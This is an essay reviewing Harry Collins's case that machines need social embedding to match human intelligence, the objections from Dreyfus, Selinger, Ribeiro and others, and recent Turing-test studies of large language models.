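# Criticisms of Harry Collins's case against strong AI, and his replies

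## What Collins argues and what the argument claims

Harry Collins is a British sociologist of science at Cardiff University who has argued since the 1980s that no machine will match human intelligence until it belongs to human society in the way people do. He is best known for his fieldwork among the physicists who detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in spacetime. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) say in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that this fieldwork lasted 45 years. Collins makes his case about computers in the books *Artificial Experts* (1990), *The Shape of Actions* (1998, with the philosopher Martin Kusch) and *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018). His target is strong AI, which here means a machine that could stand in for a person across ordinary social life and language.

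Collins's argument grew out of a study of lasers. He told Jomisko (2013), in *Harry's code*, that around 1971 he visited British laboratories that were trying to build a powerful new infrared laser, the TEA laser. A working one made concrete smoke, so it was easy to tell who had succeeded. The only builders who succeeded had spent prolonged time with people who already had a working laser. Collins concluded that learning to build the laser was more like learning a language than like collecting pieces of information.

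In *Artificial Experts*, Collins extended to computers his idea that knowledge belongs to social groups. An intelligent machine looks like a counterexample to that idea, because "a machine is not a community or a member of society" (quoted in Ennals's review of the book).

### The steps of the argument

Reduced to its steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human intelligence, and language above all, belongs to social groups. Individuals draw on it.
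2. The core of what a group knows is collective tacit knowledge, which members use without being able to write it out for an outsider.
3. People acquire that knowledge only through socialisation, that is, by living and talking among the group's members.
4. A demanding Turing test can detect whether a speaker has it.
5. So a machine without socialisation will fail a demanding Turing test.

In a Turing test, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) describes the demanding version, in which highly skilled judges have a long time to ask whatever questions they choose, so that they can probe the finer points of the machine's language.

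To support placing intelligence in groups, Collins (2021), in *The science of artificial intelligence and its critics*, points to feral children, who have human brains but grow up outside human society and do not develop normal human capacities. He also points to language, a collective product that never stops changing. In an interview with Richards for the computing institute BCS, he presents the idea as a correction to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who describes the brain as a hierarchy of pattern recognisers. Collins accepts the hierarchy for the sake of argument and adds a top layer made of the pattern recognisers in the brains of everyone the person associates with. He says people recognise a cricket bat because that layer supplies the notion of one. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, compares the individual to a thermometer, whose reading depends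 on the liquid around it.

The cases of feral children are evidence about what a human brain needs, but they settle little about machines, which might reach the same abilities by a route no child takes. The point about language is stronger. If usage keeps changing, a machine with a fixed stock of it will fall behind unless it keeps some connection with the speakers. It is harder to say what sort of connection would be enough, and much of the later dispute is about that question.

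Collins adds a forecast to this argument. In two sentences from the 2018 book, reproduced on the website Conversational Leadership, he holds that no computer will have full human-like intelligence unless it is fully embedded in normal human society, and that incremental progress on current techniques will not embed one. Embedding means being placed in a society so that socialisation can happen. A machine that passed the test without being embedded would refute the first claim, while one that became embedded through incremental progress on current techniques would refute only the forecast.

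### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not put into words, or cannot. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Collins thinks the term covers three kinds of knowledge, which are hard to separate because they mostly occur together and feel the same to the person who has them.

Relational tacit knowledge is unspoken only because nobody has yet noticed it, needed to state it or wanted to. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to two reviewers, gives the example of an expert who does not realise what a learner needs to know and so never mentions it. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it only by taking part in the group's life. Riding a bicycle through city traffic takes collective knowledge,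 because the rider has to know what other road users expect and will tolerate.

Collins argues that only collective knowledge is a barrier to machines. Someone can always state relational knowledge once the need for it becomes clear, and a programmer can then use it. Somatic knowledge is hard for people to put into words, but science can describe it. The Times Higher Education review *Heard the one about the polimorphic action?* (2000) notes that mathematical formulae can capture bicycle balancing. Collins uses the example of cycling on the Moon to show that the difficulty comes from human bodies. A bicycle topples more slowly in weak gravity, so a rider with the same knowledge could react more slowly.

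No such description exists for collective knowledge. Collins says that nobody can explicate it "as far as we can foresee", by which he means that incremental steps from present knowledge will not lead to an explication. He treats the social much as Newton treated gravity, as something with evident effects and no known mechanism. This is candid, but his central premise therefore rests on the absence of an explanation, and he accepts that some genius might supply one tomorrow.

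Under this classification, the laser study that started the argument is weak evidence for a barrier to machines. Collins now says that much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was relational. They needed contact with successful builders because nobody had yet told them the right things, though in principle somebody could have. Cases like the master baker, whom Collins analyses in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), are better evidence. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on collective tacit knowledge.

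### Polimorphic and mimeomorphic actions

In *The Shape of Actions*, Collins and Kusch apply the same distinction to human actions. A mimeomorphic action, such as a military salute, is one that people aim to perform in the same way each time, so copying the movement reproduces the action. A polimorphic action is one whose movements have to change with the social context. A greeting may be a handshake, a nod across a corridor or a shout over a fence, and if someone shook a colleague's hand every time they met in one day, the handshake would soon become annoying and no longer work as a greeting. According to the software-testing site DevelopSense, "poli-" is a pun on the Greek words for "many" and "city", while "mimeo-" refers to copying.

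The authors' own examples include the golf swing, which is mimeomorphic, and the love letter, which is polimorphic. So is telling a joke. No rule fixes when a joke is appropriate, and at some funerals it is exactly the right thing. Many activities mix the two types. Most North American drivers leave gear changing to the car, but they still have to judge how to merge into a lane and when to bend a traffic rule. Those judgements vary by society. In Britain and North America, on Collins's account, drivers rely on others to follow the rules and react with rage to violations, whereas drivers in China and India expect the unexpected and take it calmly. (A reader of DevelopSense who drives in China replied that the other drivers were upsetting all the time, so the contrast may be too neat.)

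Machines can mimic mimeomorphic actions, although Collins and Kusch do not count this as acting. Machines fail at polimorphic actions because the right movement depends on how the situation is read, which takes collective tacit knowledge. Failure to automate an action does not by itself show that it is polimorphic. *Ways of going on*, a 1997 paper on medical skill by Collins and two colleagues, warns against confusing actions that are too physically complicated to mechanise with actions that require socialisation. The same paper states without qualification that machines cannot mimic polimorphic actions. By 2010 Collins had added "for now and the foreseeable future", which makes the claim harder to refute.

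### Why conversation is a fair test

A Turing test examines only talk, so Collins needs a reason to think that talk reveals understanding of practical life. He finds it in interactional expertise, which is fluency in a specialism's language, gained by talking with its practitioners, without the ability to do the work. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) traces the term to the late 1990s, when Collins noticed that he was arguing about technical matters with gravitational-wave physicists the way they argued with one another, though he could not do their physics. He later passed for one of them in a test of written answers.

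Collins and Evans call the underlying idea the separation principle. A community needs both language and practice to create and sustain its way of seeing the world, but an individual can come to understand that world through deep enough immersion in the language alone. Understanding here means what a person can show in conversation or in answers to questions. It does not include practical skills such as playing tennis, which nobody learns through discussion alone. Collins and Evans also insist that language is much more than vocabulary and grammar because it is a social practice full of tacit knowledge, so they do not think a textbook can replace talking with the people who do the work.

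If the principle holds, fluency under hard questioning is good evidence of understanding, and a typed test is enough. The principle also separates Collins from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that people become experts through bodily practice. *A thousand words is worth a picture* (Collins and Evans, 2016) sets out this contrast. But the strongest version of the principle, that no test of language could tell a person deeply immersed in a field's talk from a practitioner, is one its proponents themselves call a bold conjecture that may be wrong.

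### Repair and the calculator

People rarely speak in complete and correct sentences, and they seldom need to, because a listener who catches half of a remark can usually work out the rest from the situation. Collins uses the word "repair" for using social context to fill gaps and correct faults in what another person or a machine produces.

His example of repair with a machine goes back to the 1990 book. Collins is 69 inches tall and wants his height in centimetres. There are 2.54 centimetres to the inch, so he keys in the multiplication:

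69 × 2.54 = 175.26

The arithmetic is correct, but 175.26 cm is not his height. Collins remarks that nobody is exactly that tall for more than a fraction of a second, because height changes with breathing, and that hair makes a difference too. The input was also too imprecise to justify the decimals, since a height given to the nearest inch could be anything from about 174 to 176.5 cm. So a person who reads the display says "175" without noticing the change. An engineer cutting a metal rod might need the decimals. The calculator shows the same digits in both cases, so the user has to know which ones matter.

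This is why Collins thinks much of a machine's apparent competence comes from the people who use it. They say the calculator is better at arithmetic than they are, but overlook the part of the arithmetic they did themselves. He sees the same oversight in theorists who treat any device that affects social life as a social being. The device takes part only because people keep making up for its faults, and it cannot do the same for them.

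An obvious objection is that a programmer could tell the calculator to round heights. Collins grants that any particular example is easy to fix once someone has pointed it out, but he argues that there is an indefinite supply of further examples, which people handle without a rule for each. The calculator illustrates this claim clearly. However, it has no access to the purpose of the sum, so its failure doesn't show that a machine with far more context would fail in the same way.

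### Six levels of AI

In the 2018 book Collins sorted the possible achievements of AI into six levels, and the 2021 paper gives a simplified version.

| Level | Collins's name | What it means | Demanding Turing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Engineered intelligence | Automatic control, from thermostats to power stations | People tend not to ask |
| II | Asymmetrical prostheses | Machines that do a human's job while people repair their faults | Fail |
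| III | Symmetrical culture-consumers | Machines that repair human speech as well as humans repair theirs | Pass |
| IV | Humanity-challenging culture-consumers | Level III ability, achieved by the same process as in humans | Pass |
| V | Autonomous human-like society | Groups of machines that develop human-like cultures of their own | Pass |
| VI | Autonomous alien society | Groups of machines with a non-human kind of intelligence | Nobody would know what to ask |

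Collins accepts that the border between Levels I and II is vague. It depends on how inclined people are to see real intelligence in the device. A calculator could belong to either level, and the voice assistants Siri and Alexa are at the top of Level II.

Collins calls the step from Level II to Level III huge. He uses "prosthesis" to mean anything that fits into society and does a job that a human once did. At Level II, people repair the machine's output but it cannot satisfactorily repair theirs, whereas at Level III repair works equally well in both directions. The standard is human performance, so a Level III machine could sometimes misunderstand people, as people misunderstand each other. But it would have to understand context as well as people do, including in situations that nobody had prepared it for. Collins illustrates the gap with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play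 chess and Go better than any human. To show Level III ability in April 2020, he writes, it would have had to make small talk about how its opponent was faring in the coronavirus crisis before it thought about a move.

Collins placed the best AI systems of 2020 at the top end of Level II, "nuzzling the boundary" but still a long way from Level III. That judgement can go out of date without affecting the definition of the levels. The higher levels matter less to the dispute. Collins doubts that anyone should try to build Level V, in case the new culture turned out to be violent.

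### What Collins does not claim

Collins leaves open the possibility that machines will simulate human intelligence. He calls deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, a "magnificent success". If a machine reaches Level III, he writes, he will be delighted and "ready to say that human intelligence has been simulated artificially", provided that its makers did not use tricks to get it through the test. In the interview with Richards, he doubted that current methods would reach that level and called for a breakthrough aimed at making social machines.

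Collins also thinks existing machines are useful. *Artificial Experts* describes an expert system, a program built from what specialists can say about their knowledge, that he and his colleagues made to help people grow semiconductor crystals. Ennals quotes a passage from the book in which Collins ranks intelligent machines among the most useful tools people have developed. Collins worries that people will defer to machines whose limits they have stopped noticing, a danger he calls the Surrender.

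Collins's criterion does not include consciousness. He states that Level III does not require it and leaves open whether Level IV would. His target therefore differs from that of the philosopher John Searle, whose 1980 use of "strong AI" made the phrase famous. Searle used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. He replied to that thesis with the Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by mechanically following written instructions. The answers are perfect, but Searle argued that nobody in the room understands them. No performance could be enough for Searle, whereas Collins would accept a good enough one. Collins's premises suggest a different objection to the room, which is that a fixed set of instructions would go out of date because Chinese keeps changing.

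His writings are not perfectly consistent on this point. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* he says that we should not speak of machines as having knowledge, because they do not share "our social and intentional life". In the abstract of the 2021 paper he sets intentions aside and requires only successful mimicry. He partly concedes the difficulty in the earlier piece, where he treats knowledge as a kind of stuff that can pass from place to place, holds that only humans are knowers, and admits that something in the combination is "not quite squared-away". A Turing test could settle only whether a machine meets the mimicry requirement.

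## Whether intelligence needs a body, a society or only conversation

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who debated Collins from the early 1990s until 2017, agreed with him that intelligence requires tacit knowledge that formal instruction cannot supply. Collins thinks people acquire this knowledge through socialisation, but Dreyfus thought they acquired it by acting in the world with their bodies. In 1967 Dreyfus published a paper called "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent".

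### Understanding surgery without operating

In *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, Collins (2008) reports Dreyfus's objection that a person who has mastered the way surgeons talk to each other does not understand surgery unless they can tell thousands of different cuts apart and judge which is appropriate. Collins replies that someone could learn to speak fluently about surgery, including the value and purpose of the cuts, and still be unable to tell two cuts apart when watching them being made. He says he talks about gravitational-wave detectors in this way.

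Collins and Dreyfus are partly disagreeing about the word "understand", since both accept that the talker cannot operate. Their dispute becomes factual when the talker has to make practical decisions. Collins (2020) says in *Interactional Imogen* that Dreyfus ended up having to claim that no sports coach could be any good without having played at the highest level, which Collins thinks is absurd. He also points to the managers of large scientific projects, who decide how other people's technical work should proceed without being able to do it themselves. These cases are strong evidence against Dreyfus's extreme claim but weaker evidence against a milder one, because most coaches have played their sport at some level.

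The surgery example also combines two abilities. Telling cuts apart depends mostly on trained perception, but judging which cut is appropriate depends on what surgeons accept as good practice. Collins made a similar point about the fighting arts, which the reviewer Charles Lowney had offered as a case of bodily knowledge because a fighter's body may respond well to a strike it has never met. Collins replied that the fighter's skill is also collective, because the group decides what counts as a right move. Hitting the other fighter over the head with a baseball bat might win the bout, but the group would not accept it as part of the art. This reply weakens Dreyfus's example, but if the kinds of tacit knowledge are nearly always mixed, hardly any real skill can show what the body contributes on its own.

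### Whether Dreyfus meant every machine

In *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence* (2008), the philosopher Evan Selinger objected that Collins, in attacking Dreyfus's position, mistook it for a criticism of all possible forms of AI. On Selinger's reading, Dreyfus's approach could show that older AI, which applied explicit rules to symbols, would fail because it lacked a body, but not that machines built on other principles would need one.

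Collins conceded that he had always read Dreyfus as making a general point about bodies and intelligence. He defended this reading because Dreyfus often wrote as though his claims were general, and Collins had taken the titles of Dreyfus's papers at face value. Collins added that if Selinger is right, many other people have misread Dreyfus too, and his own position is closer to Dreyfus's than he had thought.

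Collins then restated his claim that a machine must be embedded in social life to pass a well-designed Turing test, and added that it will probably need no more than a minimal body. He admitted that how minimal "is still being worked out". Selinger's correction therefore removes one argument that intelligence needs a body but provides none that it needs socialisation, so Collins has to support that claim with other arguments.

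### The gravitational-wave tests

Collins's best-known evidence is the test in which he passed as a physicist, after nearly a decade of close contact with the field. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes how a gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to a second physicist in the field. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read the disguised answers and tried to identify Collins's. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. *Nature* ran the story under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges", but Collins insists that it was not a hoax, because he answered from genuine understanding.

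The conditions were easier than those Collins sets for machines. Collins and Evans report that the rules banned mathematical questions, that nobody asked personal ones (such as who had supervised the candidate's doctorate), and that the organisers edited the dialogues to remove obvious signs of style. These restrictions make sense if the aim is to isolate technical understanding, but a demanding Turing test doesn't have them. The first game also didn't include anyone who ought to fail, for comparison, so it could not show how hard the questions were.

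Collins repeated the exercise in 2015 with eight new questions and more kinds of participant. The questions included what noise a detector avoids by being underground and how ten times more laser power would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies. Markers scored each answer from one ("does not know GW physics") to four ("knows GW physics"), so the maximum total was 32.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
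|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists rated Collins two points below their colleagues and six above the astronomers, who worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists. This is better evidence than the first game because it shows that general training in physics was not enough to answer well. But the groups were tiny, and the social scientists with no connection to the work could hardly tell the participants apart, so non-expert judges are of little use in this kind of test.

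The rerun also shows that expertise can go out of date when contact with a field lapses. By 2015 Collins was attending about one meeting a year. He wrongly marked the physicists down on the question about underground detectors because he still believed the main reason to build underground was to escape small changes in gravity caused by wind moving the air. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that ripples in the ground matter more.

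Collins calls this an iconic example of how such expertise decays without constant mixing with the community. But he also quotes a 2011 paper that states the newer view, so reading could have corrected his mistake. His lost familiarity with the community's members is harder to restore. When the first detection set off a flood of emails in September 2015, he saved 104 from the first two days, and he roughly knew only 20 of the 45 people who wrote them. He often could not tell how seriously to take a message, and he thinks getting to know a community's competences and biases takes years. This loss is stronger evidence that expertise needs socialisation, though neither game had a question that would have measured it.

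### Talk alone, or talk close to the work

Collins had visited the detectors he talked about, so the games cannot show that he learned from talk alone. Ribeiro and Lima pressed this objection in 2016. Ribeiro had written his doctorate under Collins and Evans, then spent a year with Dreyfus at Berkeley. Collins and Evans quote Ribeiro and Lima as saying that there is "not a single example" of expertise gained purely from language. Ribeiro and Lima distinguish learning through talk, through talk while seeing the work, and by doing the work. They hold that the type of immersion determines the level of understanding a person reaches.

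Collins and Evans answer that seeing the work may speed up learning without being necessary for it. They give the example of TAMA, a detector in Tokyo that suffered from unexplained noise. Many people blamed stray light reflecting off the inside of the tube that carries the laser beam. Collins's host told him they were wrong, because people could shake the tube without affecting the output. Collins later repeated this argument to Gary Sanders, the project manager of the American detector LIGO, and changed Sanders's mind. Sanders had not shaken the tube, and Collins cannot remember whether he himself had. The story shows that hearing about an experiment can replace doing it oneself. But both men already knew a great deal about such instruments, so the story is little evidence about whether they could have gained that background through talk.

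Tests with blind people come closer to isolating the effect of talk. Collins and Evans ran them to find where their theory broke down, and were surprised not to find it. Blind people pretended to be sighted, and sighted judges tried to identify them. One judge asked how accurately a person can see whether a tennis ball has landed out. The blind participant replied that a line judge could not tell a ball on the line from one that landed a millimetre away, and that players are seldom level with the line anyway. Sighted people who pretended to be blind did much worse. Collins attributes the difference to immersion, since blind people spend their lives among sighted people's talk and the reverse is rarely true.

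The players had lost their sight in early childhood rather than at birth, so Collins and Evans do not call the experiment perfect. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) reported a similar result in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, where they ran games with colour-blind people and people with perfect pitch. They concluded that judges could not tell people well socialised in a group's language from people who also had the practical experience.

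Ribeiro and Lima think such games measure the judges more than the pretenders, even though Ribeiro was one of the 2006 experimenters. Unlike a judge with ordinary colour vision, a colour-blind judge knows that other people wrongly suppose colour-blind drivers read traffic lights by position, and can ask about this to try to expose a pretender. Collins and Evans now agree that the judge affects the result, but say that the pretender still has to produce plausible answers. That is true, but plausible answers are easier to produce when the questions are weak, so the success of blind and colour-blind players may overstate how much they had learned.

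### What passing a test of talk means

Collins holds that a person understands a practice if skilled judges cannot tell that person's answers from a practitioner's. The judges may ask for technical judgements and even ask how an activity feels, though Collins does not expect talk to reproduce bodily experiences such as giving birth or suffering torture.

This definition suits a debate about what machines can do in conversation, but it gives Dreyfus no reason to change his mind about surgery. He counts the ability to see the difference between cuts as part of understanding, and no written answer can show that ability. Passing the test would show that a machine doesn't need a body to talk about a job, but whether it needs one to do the job depends on how much of the job is talk. Talk is a much larger part of a project manager's job than of a surgeon's.

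### Madeleine and the body behind the brain

The argument from disability began with Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She was blind and severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat used her case against Dreyfus, arguing that if she could learn language with so little use of her body, a computer without a human-like body could too. Collins agreed with Lenat about the body but still held that computers would fail because nobody could socialise them.

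Dreyfus and Selinger replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, and Ribeiro and Lima added that other people had fed, washed and loved her. Collins and Evans accept, for the sake of argument, that she had far more than a minimal body, which would make her a poor example of how little a speaker needs. But they ask where she learned about the parts of life her body kept her from experiencing, if not from conversation. This is a good question for Dreyfus, but it concerns what conversation can add for someone who already lives a human life.

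Guo (2026), in *The Body-Related Controversy in Embodied Cognition*, extends this criticism to all of Collins's experiments. The people Collins tested had mature minds, formed through years of bodily contact with the world, and drew on them when they learned to talk about something new. Guo describes a test, taken from the earlier debate, that would settle the matter but that nobody should ever run. Researchers would raise a baby from birth in a sensory-deprivation machine, with conversation as its only contact, and see whether the child became a fluent speaker.

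In *Interactional Imogen* Collins revised his own position and called his support for Lenat "over-hasty". (Imogen is an imaginary white woman who immerses herself in a black community and represents it politically. Collins uses her to argue that any human group's culture is open, in principle, to any sufficiently able human.) He now separates three senses of "body":

- The individual body is the one a particular person has, with whatever abilities it has or lacks.
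- The species body is the typical body of a species, which shaped the evolution of its brain.
- The generalised body is any body with the basic senses that humans and animals share, such as a sense of up and down.

Madeleine's individual body was unusual, but she had a human brain, which evolved along with human bodies and human speech. Cats and dogs lack such a brain, and none has learned to talk, though many grow up in human homes, in conditions that Collins considers excellent for socialisation. Computers lack one too. Collins leaves open whether engineers could build an equivalent brain without a body like ours. If they could, he thinks immersion in conversation would be enough to socialise it. He also leaves open whether it would need a generalised body, and says that those who think it would still have to prove it.

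The revision makes Collins's view more plausible but weakens the contrast he drew in 2008, when he called socialisation, rather than embodiment, the crucial element in intelligence. The example of the cats and dogs shows that socialisation does not help a creature without a suitable brain, and in every known case the body came before the socialisation. He can still say that social embedding is necessary, but existing machines might as easily fail because they have the wrong kind of brain as because they lack a social life.

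### One machine or a society of machines

Collins's critics can fairly complain that his position seems inconsistent, because he accepts that a single machine could manage with very little body but holds that a species without bodies could not develop a human-like culture. He had already distinguished these cases in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), where he wrote that a language depends on the bodies of the community that speaks it, although an individual can learn it without such a body.

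He illustrates the point with a lion. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein said that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Collins suggests that this is because most of its friends would be lions, who have no use for chairs. If humans brought up a lion cub that was capable of conversation, it would learn to recognise chairs, even though its legs do not suit them. (In 2020 he called the example fanciful, because no lion has the brain for it.)

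The distinction between the community and the individual is principled, because where a language comes from is a different question from who can learn it. The division of labour among scientists supports this distinction. A gravitational-wave specialist masters one or two of the field's practical skills and relies on talking with colleagues to understand the rest, so on most topics even specialists are in the same position as Collins. By the same reasoning, a society of machines with bodies very different from ours would develop a different culture.

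The distinction sets no lower limit on the body an individual needs. Collins says the literature does not show how many senses a body could lose before it was no longer enough for human-like intelligence. He blames the defenders of the body for this gap, but he specifies his own "minimal body" no more precisely. Until someone supplies a limit, neither Collins nor his critics can say which machines have enough of a body.

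In a survey published in 2011, Baum and two colleagues asked experts in artificial general intelligence (AI that can reason across many domains) whether such a system would need a physical robot, a virtual body or only a link through text or voice. Most sided with Collins about the body, saying that a text or voice link would probably be enough. These were opinions about systems that nobody had built, so they are weak evidence. They also don't test Collins's main claim, which is about belonging to a society, because a machine that communicates only by text might or might not belong to one.

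Baum nevertheless expects Collins to disagree with the experts, because Collins stresses face-to-face contact in his 2018 book and even considers whether robots would need something like shared meals. In a note to the 2020 paper, Collins suggests another reason why a text link might not be enough. AI may need a body that can give rise to trust, since the growth of knowledge depends on trust and he sees no way to make non-living machines trustworthy. If he is right, a machine might be able to learn to talk with very little body but need much more of one before people accepted it as one of them.

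## What would prove Collins wrong, and whether AI progress has done so

In 2008, Collins restated his prediction that no machine will pass a well-designed Turing test unless it is embedded in social life. A single counterexample would refute it. In 2024, he wrote that deep learning and large language models (neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to continue text) have succeeded because they "come nearer to reproducing socialisation" than earlier AI. He attributes their remaining errors to learning from the internet rather than from human societies.

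The explanation is much harder to refute, because Collins can say that a machine that does well was nearly embedded and that one that does badly wasn't embedded enough. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) call the success of these systems "a triumph of sociology of knowledge". They also argue that when models suddenly get better at some kind of question, it is because people have written more about it or corrected the models by hand, rather than because the models reason better. Testing the explanation would require a measure of how embedded a machine is that doesn't depend on how well it talks. One such measure would be how much of a community's talk is in the training text, and one of the Turing tests described below comes close to using it.

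### Cricket and suitcases

For the 2018 book, Collins used Google Translate to translate phrases into another language and back into English. One phrase was "I field at short leg", which in cricket means standing in a particular position close to the batter. Baum reports that the phrase came back intact from Hindi and Afrikaans, which are spoken in places where cricket is popular. It came back as "I plant with short leg" from French and "I'm on short legs" from Chinese. When Baum tried Chinese again in 2020, the result was "I am in short leg field".

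Baum, an American who doesn't know what a short leg is, could still see that this last version was wrong, because it turned the verb "field" into a noun. So a reader can catch the error without belonging to the world of cricket. The test showed that the program handled rare phrases badly, but not that it needed a social life to handle them well.

Collins's other favourite test was the Winograd schema, a sentence with a pronoun that readers can resolve only by using everyday knowledge. His example is "The trophy would not fit the suitcase because it was too small". A French translator has to make "it" feminine because it refers to the suitcase (*la valise*), but if the last word were "big", the pronoun would refer to the trophy and be masculine. Collins said translation programs failed because they lacked knowledge of the social world of trophies and suitcases, which the internet did not represent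 when the example was invented. He recalls that at a contest in New York based on such sentences, AI companies either refused to take part or entered machines that did very badly.

In September 2020 Ernest Davis, one of the computer scientists behind the contest, told Collins that machines could now handle around 90% of the schemas. Collins replied in a footnote that this "makes no differences" to his argument, because there were many similar problems machines could not handle. He added in a postscript that humans normally score around 100%, that the gap seemed to be one of quality rather than quantity, and that the gains looked like "Band-aids", not a deep breakthrough.

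This reply is partly right, because once an example becomes famous, its solution enters the text that machines learn from, and a fixed list of sentences gets easier over time. Collins points out that his own discussion of the suitcase helps machines in this way. But in the same paper he calls Davis's challenge "decisive" against the AIs of its day. If failing the challenge was strong evidence that machines lacked social understanding, passing most of it should be at least some evidence that they had acquired it.

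How hard critics have to look for a new example of failure also matters, not just whether they can find one. Collins touches on this in 2024, when he says that finding another example of a chatbot's errors "might have taken a little longer". Researchers could measure that effort. If it kept rising, failures would be getting rarer, even if critics could always find another.

Collins's recent examples are harder than his earlier ones. In one, he and his colleagues told a set of language models that the LIGO detector had found a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked them to write up the finding for a physics journal. Only one or two models identified the neutron star's mass as impossible, since the limit is about 2.5 solar masses. None identified the other problem, that LIGO could not detect such a system because the signal's frequency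 would be too low.

These are real mistakes that would embarrass a specialist. But the researchers did not give the same prompt to any humans, and being told to write up a finding discourages anyone from questioning it. They also admit that composing the prompts took "quite a bit of expertise". Most people would fail this test too, so it is weak evidence about whether a machine could stand in for a person in ordinary life. Collins and colleagues think AI's critics should produce as many such demonstrations as possible. That is a good way to warn the public, but no one can tell from a collection of failures how often machines fail.

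### Turing tests with language models

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 games in which a judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then picked which one was human. The judges were students and people recruited online. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. LLaMa-3.1 reached 56% with the same instructions.

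The persona was a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without it, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Bergen concluded that the models could appear human but were less good at working out how to. Collins could fairly say that people had supplied some of the social understanding the models needed to appear human. He could also point out that students were slightly better judges than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask about the campus they shared with the human player.

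Five minutes is also very short for a judge who has to split it between two conversations. In a later version, Jones and Bergen allowed 15 minutes and used GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. Judges identified GPT-5 correctly in 41% of its games, which is still worse than guessing.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, got the opposite result when they removed the time limit. Judges at a New Zealand university took about 14 minutes on average and identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. For comparison, the researchers ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, and judges identified the man in only 16 of 37 games. Judges were not significantly more accurate in longer games, so time does not seem to explain the difference between the two. The model was old and had peculiar instructions to reply in formal language, in at most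 two sentences, with frequent grammatical mistakes. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their result may hold for other language models, but newer evidence makes that doubtful.

That evidence comes from Finland and from Collins's own tradition of research. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish and scored the games as Collins and Evans score theirs. Each of 36 participants questioned a person and the model, usually about five times, in a game that lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The researchers did not write a persona. They described the experiment to the model and let it write its own instructions, which removes much of the objection to Jones and Bergen's design. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The identification ratio is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided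 by the total:

(17 − 16) / 36 = 0.03

A ratio of 0 means judges did no better than chance, and 1 means they were always right. With so few games, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.36, so the judges may have had a modest advantage that the study was too small to detect.

| Test | Model | Length of game | Judges | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, first version | GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | Students and online participants | 27% |
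| Jones and Bergen, longer version | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | Online participants | 41% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit, average 14 minutes | University community, without AI experts | 97% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 with its own persona | No limit, 30 to 100 minutes | Volunteers from a Finnish university's participant pool | 47% (8% undecided) |

None of these tests fully meets Collins's conditions, because none used judges chosen for their skill. The Finnish test comes closest, because its judges could ask anything, had no time limit, and knew everyday Finnish life firsthand, which is the knowledge Collins says a machine lacks.

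The judges didn't know what the machine could do. In 23 interim judgements, they treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. In earlier games between humans, attention to language had been the most reliable way to catch a pretender. Judges who looked for known weaknesses of language models did better, so a panel that understood both Finnish life and AI might well have caught the machine. But if only people who know the technology can tell the difference, the machine has already gone a long way towards standing in for a person.

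The Finnish result also bears on Collins's explanation. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the model would fail, partly because Finnish makes up little of the training text and everyday spoken Finnish is probably rarer still. Earlier work had found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who grew up in the country, had trouble passing as majority Finns. If a machine's fluency depends on how much of a community's talk it has absorbed, Finnish was a good language in which to look for failure. The model may have read enough Finnish, whatever its share of the total, but Collins could have counted a failure as support, so the success should count somewhat against him.

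Segersven and Henttonen also mention a test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but was unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. Collins could attribute this to too little immersion in climbers' talk, and Dreyfus to the lack of a body.

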